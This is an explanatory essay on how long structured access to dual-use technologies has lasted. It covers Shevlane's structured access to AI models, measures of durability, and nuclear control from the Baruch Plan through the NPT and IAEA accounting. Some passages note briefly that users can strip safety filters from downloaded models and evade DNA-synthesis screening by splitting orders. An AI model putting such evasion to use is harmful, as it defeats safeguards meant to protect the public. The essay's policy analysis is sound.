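# How Long Structured Access to Dual-Use Technologies Has Lasted

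## What structured access is and how to tell whether it lasted

Structured access lets approved users use a technology on conditions that someone else sets and enforces. Governments and companies apply it to dual-use technologies, meaning materials, organisms, tools or bodies of knowledge that can be used for good or harm. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb. Fentanyl relieves pain in surgery and kills people who buy it on the street.

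Structured access sits between monopoly and free release. In a monopoly, one holder or a very small closed group keeps the technology. A ban that leaves almost no lawful users belongs at the same end of the range, because hardly anyone benefits. Free release lets anyone obtain and use the technology without permission. Many degrees of access lie between the two. For AI models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, lists levels ranging from systems that outsiders cannot use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to models whose every component anyone may download and change.

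"Dual-use" also has an older and narrower meaning. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, EU export law defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military purposes, including software and technology. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* traces the term back to 1993, when it referred to products with legitimate applications that could also be used in weapons of mass destruction. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* describes a recent shift toward describing dual use in terms of benefit and harm, as writers turned to dangers to civilians. The wider meaning suits drugs and pathogens better because they can cause harm that isn't military, such as overdoses.

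Cold medicine is an everyday example. Pseudoephedrine clears a blocked nose but is also an ingredient of methamphetamine, so since 2006 American shops have had to keep it behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. According to the US medicines regulator, the FDA (2017), a customer may buy up to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days, must show photo identification, and generally signs a logbook. A person with a cold can still get the medicine, but someone who wants enough for a drug laboratory has to visit many shops or recruit many buyers, and leaves signatures in the logbooks. The shop counter is a bottleneck, meaning a scarce input, supplier or facility that users must go through and where access can therefore be controlled.

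### Lending a tool instead of handing over information

The term "structured access" comes from AI. Toby Shevlane introduced it in a 2022 chapter, which he summarised in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, as a way out of a dilemma for AI laboratories. A laboratory that publishes a model for download lets researchers study it and businesses build on it, but usually cannot find out what people do with it, let alone stop them. Withholding the model prevents misuse but also loses its benefits, and outsiders cannot check whether it is safe. Shevlane proposed that the developer keep the model and let others use it remotely, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-3.

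Structured access needs two sets of controls. Controls on use determine who may use the system and for what. The developer writes rules, watches for violations and cuts off people who commit them. Controls on modification and reproduction prevent users from getting around those rules by altering the system or copying it. Controls on use accomplish little alone, because a user who has the software can delete the filter that blocks dangerous requests. For this reason, Shevlane preferred cloud services to software that runs on the user's own machine.

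Structured access rests on the distinction between giving people information and letting them use a tool. Suppose an engineer discovers how to open a common make of safe, which would help locksmiths and burglars alike. If she publishes the method, she can only choose how much to reveal. Locksmiths can't use it without the decisive step, but including that step lets burglars use it too. Shevlane similarly thinks that releasing part of a design rarely works, because the user knows either too little to use it or enough to misuse it. The engineer does better to build a tool, keep it in her workshop and open safes for people who can prove ownership. She can then refuse a customer, record every job, and close the workshop if burglars learn to forge proof of ownership.

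Shevlane applied the idea outside AI, to DNA synthesis. A company that makes sequences to order can check the order and the customer while keeping control of the means of production.

The argument against partial release is weaker where the missing part is expensive and physical. A physicist may understand a bomb design perfectly but have no plutonium, so much of the knowledge can circulate while control rests on the material. The argument is strongest for software, because anyone who has a complete description of a program more or less has the program.

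Another advantage of structured access is that the developer can withdraw it. Shevlane connected this with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent. A developer who discovers serious harm can restrict or end the service, but nobody can recall a file from thousands of private computers.

However, the line between sharing a tool and sharing information about it shifts. Researchers want to see inside a model, adapt it to their own data, or examine versions from earlier in its training, and each of these kinds of access reveals something about how the model works. Shevlane treated how much a developer can expose before an attacker can steal the model as an open research problem. His Oxford thesis, *The artefacts of intelligence* (Shevlane, 2023), drew on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between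 2019 and 2021. Open sharing was routine and expected among them, and he concluded that this worked against restriction and gave new rules an insecure footing.

Proposals for structured access also differ on who sets the conditions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that Shevlane's scheme, like other prominent proposals for releasing AI models, leaves the decision to the developer. It would have regulators run the tiers of access instead. Shevlane had already suggested that a laboratory might delegate decisions about permitted applications to a neutral third party, and that governments might eventually rule some applications out.

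### Where control can take hold

An access rule has to attach to something, and much depends on what.

Control of a material is the easiest kind to check, at least when the material is scarce and does not multiply. Inspectors can weigh it, seal it and compare the amount with the records. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) stresses that digital and biological artefacts are far harder to account for than fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Someone can grow enough bacteria from one vial to fill a thousand others, and an inspector would still find the original in the freezer.

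Where counting fails, a regulator can restrict who may hold the technology based on their training and record. This works as long as the vetting predicts behaviour. Regulators can also control access through suppliers if users have few to choose from. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* counts DNA synthesis companies and cloud-computing firms among such gateways. It reports that customers can evade DNA screening by splitting an order into fragments or redesigning a sequence with AI, and that cloud firms verify their customers inconsistently. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI in research. It recommends basing control on computing power, which takes substantial physical resources, because algorithms and data are easy to copy.

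Knowledge is the hardest thing to control once it has spread, so proposals to control it try to keep it in one place. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes keeping the most hazardous biological data in trusted research environments. Approved researchers would sign an agreement tying them to a stated project, then work on the data remotely inside the environment instead of receiving a copy. Reviewers would check the results before anything left.

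The provider of a remote service can see each request and vary its response depending on who is asking. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes that an AI developer refuse most users' requests for working demonstrations of software attacks, but grant them to security researchers who have proved their identity. The scheme needs a filter that recognises dangerous requests however they are worded, and an identity check that impostors cannot pass.

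The four arrangements compared here attach their rules at different points:

| Arrangement | Object of control | Who grants access | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material, and the facilities and equipment that handle it | Supplier governments, on condition that the International Atomic Energy Agency may inspect | 1957 |
| US select-agent rules | Listed pathogens and toxins, and the people and laboratories that hold them | US health and agriculture authorities, after a security check | 1996 law on transfers; 2002 law on possession |
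| Controlled-substance scheduling | Listed drugs, from manufacture to prescription | National drug authorities; for patients, a licensed prescriber | 1961 treaty; 1970 US law |
| AI models behind an interface | A remote service | The company that built the model | 2020 |

Only in the last row does a private seller decide who gets in.

### Four tests of durability

The simplest test is whether the rules survive, with the law still in force, the office still open and the licence still compulsory. This is easy to check, but an organisation that achieves little can still pass. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organisations from 1950 onward and counted one as alive only if it met at least yearly and made some progress toward its stated purpose. About 52 percent qualified. Around 10 percent were dead, and nearly 38 percent were what she called zombies,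 which kept their offices open but achieved little. One standard dataset records the Arab Maghreb Union only as existing, although its members did not meet in full for eighteen years. Inactivity does not always mean failure, though. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, recommends judging an organisation against its own past activity, and notes that a stagnant one can preserve legal authority and expertise for use when politics changes.

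Coverage is the share of all actual access to a technology that goes through the controlled route. Suppose a government now licenses the safe-opening tool from the earlier example. In the first year 100 people use the tool, 95 with a licence and 5 with stolen copies, so coverage is 95 percent. Five years later a foreign firm begins to sell an equivalent online, and by the tenth year 120 people hold licences and 380 use the foreign version. Coverage has fallen to 120 out of 500, or 24 percent, even though the law has not changed, the number of licence holders has grown, and inspectors have found no violations among them.

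*Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) describes the general mechanism, in which people deliberately keep a rule in place while changing circumstances alter its effect. Its example is the US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress passes a new law. Opponents of a rule can therefore weaken it by blocking updates, without having to repeal it.

Coverage has two weaknesses as a measure. The licensing office knows how many users have a licence but has to estimate how many don't, since people who avoid a licence do not report themselves. Coverage also counts all users equally. Ninety-five percent coverage may be excellent for a drug, where harm grows roughly with the quantity that leaks, but poor for a pathogen, where one missing vial could start an epidemic.

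Lead time is the time between a capability appearing under control and an equivalent becoming available without control. It was five years for the safe-opening tool. A control with low coverage today may still have provided a useful delay, in this case time for manufacturers to redesign their safes. Such a delay is the practical answer to the Collingridge dilemma if somebody uses it to learn what the technology does and to prepare.

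To tell whether structured access lasted, we have to judge what counts as an equivalent. US officials make this judgement under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. They ask whether a country can actually get an item from a non-US source, in comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. Comparable quality includes function, technological approach, performance, ease of maintenance and service life. For countries outside the rule's restricted list, an item that a cooperating government sells only under a similar licence ordinarily does not count as available.

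If officials find that all the criteria are met, the Secretary of Commerce lifts the national-security control or approves the licence, unless there is a foreign-policy reason to refuse it. The President can override the finding, but must then actively negotiate with the source countries to end the foreign supply. The same logic applies to other technologies. Once a good substitute exists, keeping the control unchanged achieves little, so the authority can either abandon it or try to extend it to the new supplier.

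The remaining test is whether access has drifted toward either extreme, free release or monopoly. Falling coverage is drift toward free release. (Hacker and colleagues use "drift" more narrowly, for the effect of leaving a rule alone while circumstances change.) Movement toward monopoly is harder to notice, because nothing leaks and the authority can report a clean record. The signs are fewer approved users, longer waits, and conditions so burdensome that legitimate users give up. The motive for these restrictions may not be safety. Hacker and colleagues use "conversion" for redirecting a rule toward a purpose its makers did not intend, as when American corporations used the Sherman Antitrust Act, a law against business trusts, against labour unions. A firm that wants fewer competitors could redirect an access rule in the same way, and Shevlane acknowledged that AI laboratories may keep models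 private for commercial advantage.

### The selection problem

People who ask why access controls last tend to think first of those that lasted, which can badly mislead them. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist by 2015, although scholars had long assumed that such organisations almost never die. This share is far above Gray's 10 percent, partly because the data cover two world wars and every field, including security, where organisations die more often than average. Technical and scientific bodies die less often.

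Her complaint about method applies directly to access controls. Long-lived organisations may share some feature, but we can't tell whether it helped them last unless we also check whether the ones that no longer exist had it. If every control had an inspectorate, including those that collapsed, then inspectorates can't explain why some controls survived.

Memory can also make control seem less successful than it was. Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people remember dangerous new weapons and spectacular failures of arms control, while technologies that governments considered and dropped get little attention. By his count, states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. His cases concern restraint in building a technology, not sharing one on conditions, but they are still a reason not to assume that control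 usually fails.

All four arrangements in the table are still operating, so the sample is biased toward success. Two failed controls, on encryption and on satellite images, partly correct for this, but they cannot represent all the licensing schemes that lapsed and left little record. The AI arrangement is also hard to judge because it is only about six years old. When nuclear safeguards were that age, in 1963, the treaty that now requires most countries to accept them did not exist.

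## Nuclear technology: supply in exchange for inspection

In the summer of 1945 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb, and a year later Congress wrote that monopoly into law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all fissionable material in the country, along with every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. The Commission could not supply this material to foreign governments. It also could not exchange information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed secret atomic data to a foreign country to give that country an advantage faced up to 20 years in prison. If the person had meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death.

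The Act already provided for a kind of structured access inside the country. The Commission could distribute fissionable material for research and medical treatment, in amounts too small for a bomb, and had to recall it from anyone who broke safety rules or used it for anything other than the stated purpose. The FBI investigated people before they could see secret data. Congress also told the Commission to refuse industrial licences that would help a company monopolise the field. Foreigners had no such access, including the British, who had been junior partners in building the bomb.

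### The failure of international ownership

In the months before the Act passed, the US government was also working on a plan to hand the monopoly to an international body. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired a committee on the subject, but a board of consultants under David Lilienthal developed most of the ideas. The board's leading expert was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants first tried to design an inspection system. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, finished in March 1946, concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard as long as nations ran their own atomic industries.

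The consultants thought that a ban enforced only by promises and inspections would encourage secret evasion. A reactor that generates power also produces plutonium, so a country with a peaceful nuclear industry is already part of the way to a bomb. They expected each country to suspect its rivals of cheating and therefore be tempted to cheat first.

They proposed to end the rivalry by removing national ownership. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would have had exclusive control of all dangerous activities, from uranium mining to research on explosives. Nations could have run research laboratories and safer power reactors under its licence. Cheating would have been easier to recognise because any national enrichment plant would have been illegal, whereas an inspector who finds one today has to work out what it is for. The Authority would also have spread its own plants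 among countries so that no single state could seize them all if the arrangement collapsed. The plan mistakenly assumed that the Authority could supply "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a weapon. Such fuel is not technically possible, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. In his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to block it. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. He also wanted the Authority to survey the world's uranium and thorium early, while the United States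 would give up its bombs only after the whole system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss how to check compliance. The veto would stay. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side changed its position over the next six months. When the UN commission voted on Baruch's proposal at the end of December, ten members supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

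The order of the steps mattered because each one helped one side more than the other. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union could bargain only with information about its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States gave up anything. Inspection raised a similar problem, because inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seen much of what Stalin considered essential to Soviet security.

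Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that it failed for several reasons, each enough on its own. Many American officials expected to keep the monopoly for years and saw no reason to trade it away, while Stalin was committed to building a bomb. The evidence on the Soviet side is thinner, but the documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

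### From a lost monopoly to Atoms for Peace

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted just over four years. Two senior government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted in September 1944 that other countries could catch up in about that time. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviets lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium. But Soviet spies had penetrated the project, and in August 1945 the US government published a semi-technical history of it. The government did so partly at Groves's urging, to justify the expense and define what scientists could discuss. The Soviet secret police had the history translated and printed 30,000 copies.

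Britain tested a bomb in October 1952, although the United States had withheld information from its ally under the 1946 Act. Congress had already begun to loosen the Act with *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed the Commission to pass certain restricted data to other nations.

By then the monopoly was doing little to protect American security and was weakening American influence, since other countries would soon be able to sell reactors. In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that governments should contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for power, farming and medicine. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (Hua, Desai et al., 2022) describes this "Atoms for Peace" programme as an exchange in which the United States would share its technology and the rest of the world would forgo nuclear weapons. The next year Congress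 kept the ban on exchanging restricted data with other nations but added an exception for exchanges authorised by the new Atomic Energy Act (*Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended*).

In practice, the United States signed an agreement with each recipient. For example, it would ship a research reactor with enriched uranium to fuel it. The recipient promised not to use either for weapons and let inspectors check. The main role of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957, came to be inspection in these exchanges. It never became the large bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described, because suppliers preferred to deal with customers directly.

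Lilienthal's consultants had rejected this arrangement, in which nations owned the industry and outsiders inspected it. Governments could agree to it because it required far less of them. The superpowers kept their weapons, and a country that wanted no foreign help did not have to admit inspectors. Inspection also covered only what had been supplied, so a country could have inspectors in an imported reactor and none in a reactor it had built itself on the neighboring site.

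### What the treaty trades

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons closed that gap for its members. A committee of 18 nations negotiated the treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These states promise not to help others get nuclear weapons, and all other parties promise not to make or acquire them. Four further articles set out most of the bargain.

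Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to sign an agreement that lets the IAEA check all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, including material it produced itself. Hua and colleagues report that 178 such states had agreements in force by September 2021. The article also bars all parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the IAEA can inspect the material involved. The five nuclear-weapon states are not required to admit inspectors, though all have volunteered some of their civilian facilities for inspection.

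Article IV covers supply. It recognises every party's right to develop peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties that can share equipment, materials and information to do so. It does not adopt the consultants' distinction between safe and dangerous activities, so many governments read it as allowing a member to enrich uranium or separate plutonium if the purpose is peaceful and inspectors have access.

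Under Article VI, all parties commit to negotiating in good faith toward ending the arms race and toward nuclear disarmament. This was the nuclear-weapon states' main offer in return for other states' restraint, and it sets no deadline or number of warheads.

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it does not need their approval. The same article limited the treaty to 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

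Articles IV and X together allow a country to join the treaty, import a reactor, train its engineers, build an enrichment plant under inspection and then give notice of withdrawal. It would leave with most of what it needed for a bomb. The treaty therefore depends on members continuing to find membership worthwhile.

Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have good reasons to stay. A country such as Brazil or South Korea gets access to fuel, reactors and medical isotopes, and inspections give it some assurance that its neighbours are not secretly building nuclear weapons. If it left, it would lose that assurance just as its neighbours began to wonder about its intentions. The nuclear-weapon states get fewer nuclear rivals and legal recognition of their special position. Companies that export reactors are less likely to lose orders to competitors that ask for fewer safeguards.

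### India's test and the supplier lists

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA did not inspect the reactor. Canada and the United States had given up their control over these supplies in return for a promise that they and India interpreted differently.

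Some suppliers had already been working out which exports Article III covered. The Zangger Committee, named after its first chairman, began meeting in 1971. In 1974 it published a "trigger list" of items whose export requires inspection, including reactors, fuel factories, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and their main components. According to Hua and colleagues, the list covers equipment especially designed or prepared for processing, using or producing fissionable material. It leaves out ordinary goods such as steel and screws, which are also used in bombs, because listing them would put much ordinary trade under nuclear inspection.

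The committee included only treaty members, which left out France, a major exporter. After the Indian test, the United States therefore brought France, the Soviet Union and four other suppliers together in London from 1975 to agree on common rules. These suppliers became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. Its guidelines, published in 1978, went further than the treaty by requiring buyers to guard the material and to resell it only under similar conditions. Suppliers were also to be especially cautious about exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, regardless of what Article IV allowed buyers.

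A trigger list still misses ordinary industrial goods. A high-precision machine tool can shape parts for an aircraft or for a gas centrifuge, the fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium. In 1992, after inspectors discovered how much of this equipment Iraq had bought for a secret weapons programme, the group added a second list for dual-use goods. The exporting government decides whether to license these exports based on who the buyer is and what the goods are for, and the buyer's nuclear material does not have to be inspected. The group also agreed that year to supply trigger-list items only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear material, no longer just the imported part.

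The lists also determine which new technologies stay outside inspection. Both trigger lists exclude fusion reactors, which join light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. Hua and colleagues argue that fusion reactors should stay off the lists and that export licensing is enough, because a fusion plant would have to be substantially altered to make bomb material. Several of them have a commercial interest in the question because they work for or advise the fusion industry, including Hua and Desai, who are employees of the fusion company Helion Energy.

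The group's rules are voluntary, and its members have made exceptions. In 2008, at American urging, they let India buy reactors and fuel even though it had nuclear weapons and remained outside the treaty. In return, India put its civilian reactors under inspection but kept its military ones closed to inspectors. Supporters saw the deal as extending inspection to a large nuclear industry. Treaty members could reasonably ask why they had given up nuclear weapons for a benefit that India received while keeping its own.

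### Nine nuclear-armed states

At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy worried that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four, and that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25. Today there are nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

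Nine nuclear-armed countries is much better than 25, but the difference does not measure what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to stress the danger. Forecasts of the time also tended to assume that countries able to build a bomb would want one, but many did not strongly want one or relied on an ally's weapons. The list of countries that did build weapons is better evidence of the treaty's effect. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and South Africa built its bombs before joining. North Korea is the only country that was a party to the treaty and went on to test a weapon.

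North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but the inspection agreement that Article III requires took effect only in 1992. Inspectors who arrived that year found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. In March 1993 it announced that it would withdraw, then suspended the decision one day before the three-month notice period ended. After a deal with the United States collapsed, it ended the suspension in January 2003 and said it therefore needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, and the usual count of 191 parties still includes North Korea. The Security Council imposed no penalty for leaving, and its sanctions came after the test, too late to keep North Korea from getting a bomb.

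The supplier controls failed in a different way. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. He led the enrichment programme behind Pakistan's bomb, and from the late 1980s he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They ordered components from workshops in several countries and shipped them through Dubai, so they did not need to buy a complete plant, which would have been on every trigger list. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later and handed over documents that included a warhead design.

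Khan's customers were all treaty members when they first bought from him. He could supply them because a country outside the treaty had acquired the technology and because the suppliers' club did not include every country able to manufacture the parts. In 2004 the Security Council responded by requiring all states to adopt export controls and to outlaw such trade by private groups. This extended the duty to Malaysia and Dubai, but training customs officers to recognise centrifuge parts is harder than passing a law.

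### Does the bargain restrain or equip?

Supplying reactors might discourage countries from building bombs by giving them something to lose, or make them more likely to build bombs by teaching them how. Matthew Fuhrmann tested the second possibility in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). He compared more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements, signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000, with whether and when each country began a weapons programme. Countries that had received civilian help were more likely to start a programme and to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat. About 80 percent of the countries that began weapons programmes had received civilian help first. The exceptions were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which began before such help existed.

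The 80 percent figure is less damning than it sounds, because many countries received help and never sought a bomb. Cause may also run the other way, since a government considering a weapon has an extra reason to ask for a reactor. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), studied nuclear power programmes rather than signed agreements and found that countries with such programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. He accepted that the programmes add technical skill, but argued that they also attract attention to any secret weapons work and leave the country more exposed to a cutoff of foreign fuel. Both results could be right, because an agreement to cooperate is different from a working power industry.

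Miller's earlier paper, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), examined the penalty for breaking the bargain. It combined statistics on nuclear programmes since 1950 with a new dataset of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Sanctions rarely stopped an existing weapons programme. However, after US laws in the late 1970s made the threat credible, countries that depended on the United States for trade or protection became much less likely to start one. The governments that still did so were mostly isolated and had little to lose. Counting only imposed sanctions therefore makes them look ineffective, because it leaves out the leaders whom the threat deterred. The effect of the threat is hard to separate from that of American military protection, which dependent countries often had and which gave them less need for a bomb.

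Research on treaty membership has a similar selection problem. Countries with no interest in nuclear weapons give up nothing by signing, so members would look restrained even if the treaty did nothing. In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), which covers 1939 to 1992, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that parties were less likely to begin weapons programmes but that the treaty's existence had not reduced proliferation worldwide. This is roughly what one would see if most of the countries that joined were already willing to go without nuclear weapons. To address the selection problem, Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), estimated governments' underlying preferences from their record of joining other treaties and compared parties with non-parties of similar outlook. Membership was still associated with a lower chance of pursuing nuclear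 weapons.

Fuhrmann's two results can both be true, because help with reactors can make a country more able to build a weapon while the commitment attached to that help makes it less likely to try. However, the estimates rest on few cases. Only ten countries have ever built their own nuclear weapons, so reclassifying a few programmes or changing their starting dates can shift the results.

### The charge of discrimination and the 2026 conference

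Critics have called the treaty discriminatory since the negotiations. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons because they tested one before a cutoff date, and forbids them to everyone else. After India's 1998 tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". The inspections are also unequal, because a non-nuclear-weapon state must open its whole peaceful nuclear industry to them, while a nuclear-weapon state chooses which facilities to offer.

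Defenders reply that the treaty did not create the inequality. Five countries already had the bomb in 1968, and a rule that treated everyone alike would have had to either make them disarm immediately, which they would have refused to do, or let every country arm. The states without nuclear weapons also gain most from their neighbours' restraint. Defenders can point to the fall in nuclear warheads worldwide from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000. This reply is strongest while Article VI is producing progress towards disarmament, and the trend is now against that. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has expired, and China is expanding its arsenal.

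The parties argued about these issues again in New York in spring 2026, at the treaty's review conference, which is held roughly every five years. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document. Earlier review conferences had also failed, including those in 1980, 1990 and 2005, but Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this was the first time three in a row had failed.

Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the final deadlock to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that negotiators had removed a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward. In 2022 Russia had rejected wording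 about the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied, and in 2015 the United States had blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, though they cannot ignore them.

That would help them finish a document, but the dispute over Iran is also about the bargain itself. The American delegation considers Iran a violator that has enriched uranium beyond any civilian need while refusing inspectors access. Iran's delegation replied that two nuclear-armed states had bombed Iran, a country without nuclear weapons, even though it had accepted inspection. Other governments can conclude either that membership makes them safer or that it doesn't.

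The five nuclear-weapon states were also an obstacle, along with Iran. They worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text, though they agreed on little else. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last draft no longer contained criticism of expanding arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, or the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. A reference to North Korea's programme was also gone.

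The failure changed no legal obligations, and inspections and export licensing do not depend on a conference document. But the American representative suggested that the review process might have lost its relevance. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five nuclear-weapon states not to assume that others would keep their promises if the five neglected Article VI. The abandoned draft would have had the five discuss their national reports in person with the other parties at the next review conference, in 2031.

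## How inspectors count nuclear material

The IAEA checks nuclear material much as an auditor checks a company's accounts. The operator of a plant keeps a record of its uranium and plutonium, the government forwards the record to the IAEA, and inspectors check that the material is there. They try to detect any diversion of material early enough for other governments to respond, and the risk of early detection should deter a government from trying. They don't guard the material and cannot stop a government from taking it. Removing material "for purposes unknown" also counts as diversion, so inspectors do not have to prove that anyone is building a bomb.

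### From declaration to conclusion

Before a country opens a reprocessing plant, for example, which dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium, its government sends the IAEA a description of the building, the equipment and the route the material will take. Inspectors visit to check that the plant matches the description. Governments must now send the first details as soon as they decide to build; an older rule let them wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Full accounting starts once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so it doesn't cover mines and ore mills.

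The IAEA then divides the plant into material balance areas, each with its own account. Staff must be able to measure what enters an area, what leaves it and what is inside. One area might cover the pool of spent fuel, another the tanks and pipes used for chemical separation, and another the vault of finished plutonium powder. If plutonium goes missing, the separate accounts help show where.

Nuclear material is easy to measure when it comes in separate items. Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies at a power reactor and read their serial numbers, and a single missing assembly needs an explanation. Liquids and powders are harder to measure. Staff weigh containers, read tank levels and send samples to a laboratory, or they measure the radiation from a closed container, but all these methods have errors. Some plutonium also sticks to the equipment or ends up in waste, where staff can measure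 it only roughly.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to keep their findings valid between visits. After measuring the material in a container, an inspector can seal it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, the measurement still holds. Cameras record movements around stores and reactors. Inspectors call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and if they lose it, they have to measure the material again.

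About once a year, the operator of a plant that handles nuclear material in liquid or powder form clears out the equipment and measures all the material on site. Inspectors compare the results with the plant's accounting records and measure a random sample themselves. They also look for dummy fuel assemblies and for material that the government has borrowed from another plant for the visit.

Each year the IAEA reports a conclusion for every country it inspects. The wording depends on how much the country has opened to inspection. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes the conclusion for India, Israel and Pakistan. That conclusion covers only the items under safeguards, so it gives no assurance about the rest of their nuclear industries, including their weapons programmes.

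### How much matters, and how soon

The IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity to set how large a loss inspectors should be able to detect. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 percent of the atoms are the fissile isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for material lost during manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

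Inspectors also have a deadline, which depends on how long a government would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The conversion times assume that it has already built the necessary workshops and tested the process. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary gives the standard deadlines, which it calls timeliness goals:

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
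|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium; unused highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium; 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days for metal; 1–3 weeks for most other forms | One month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

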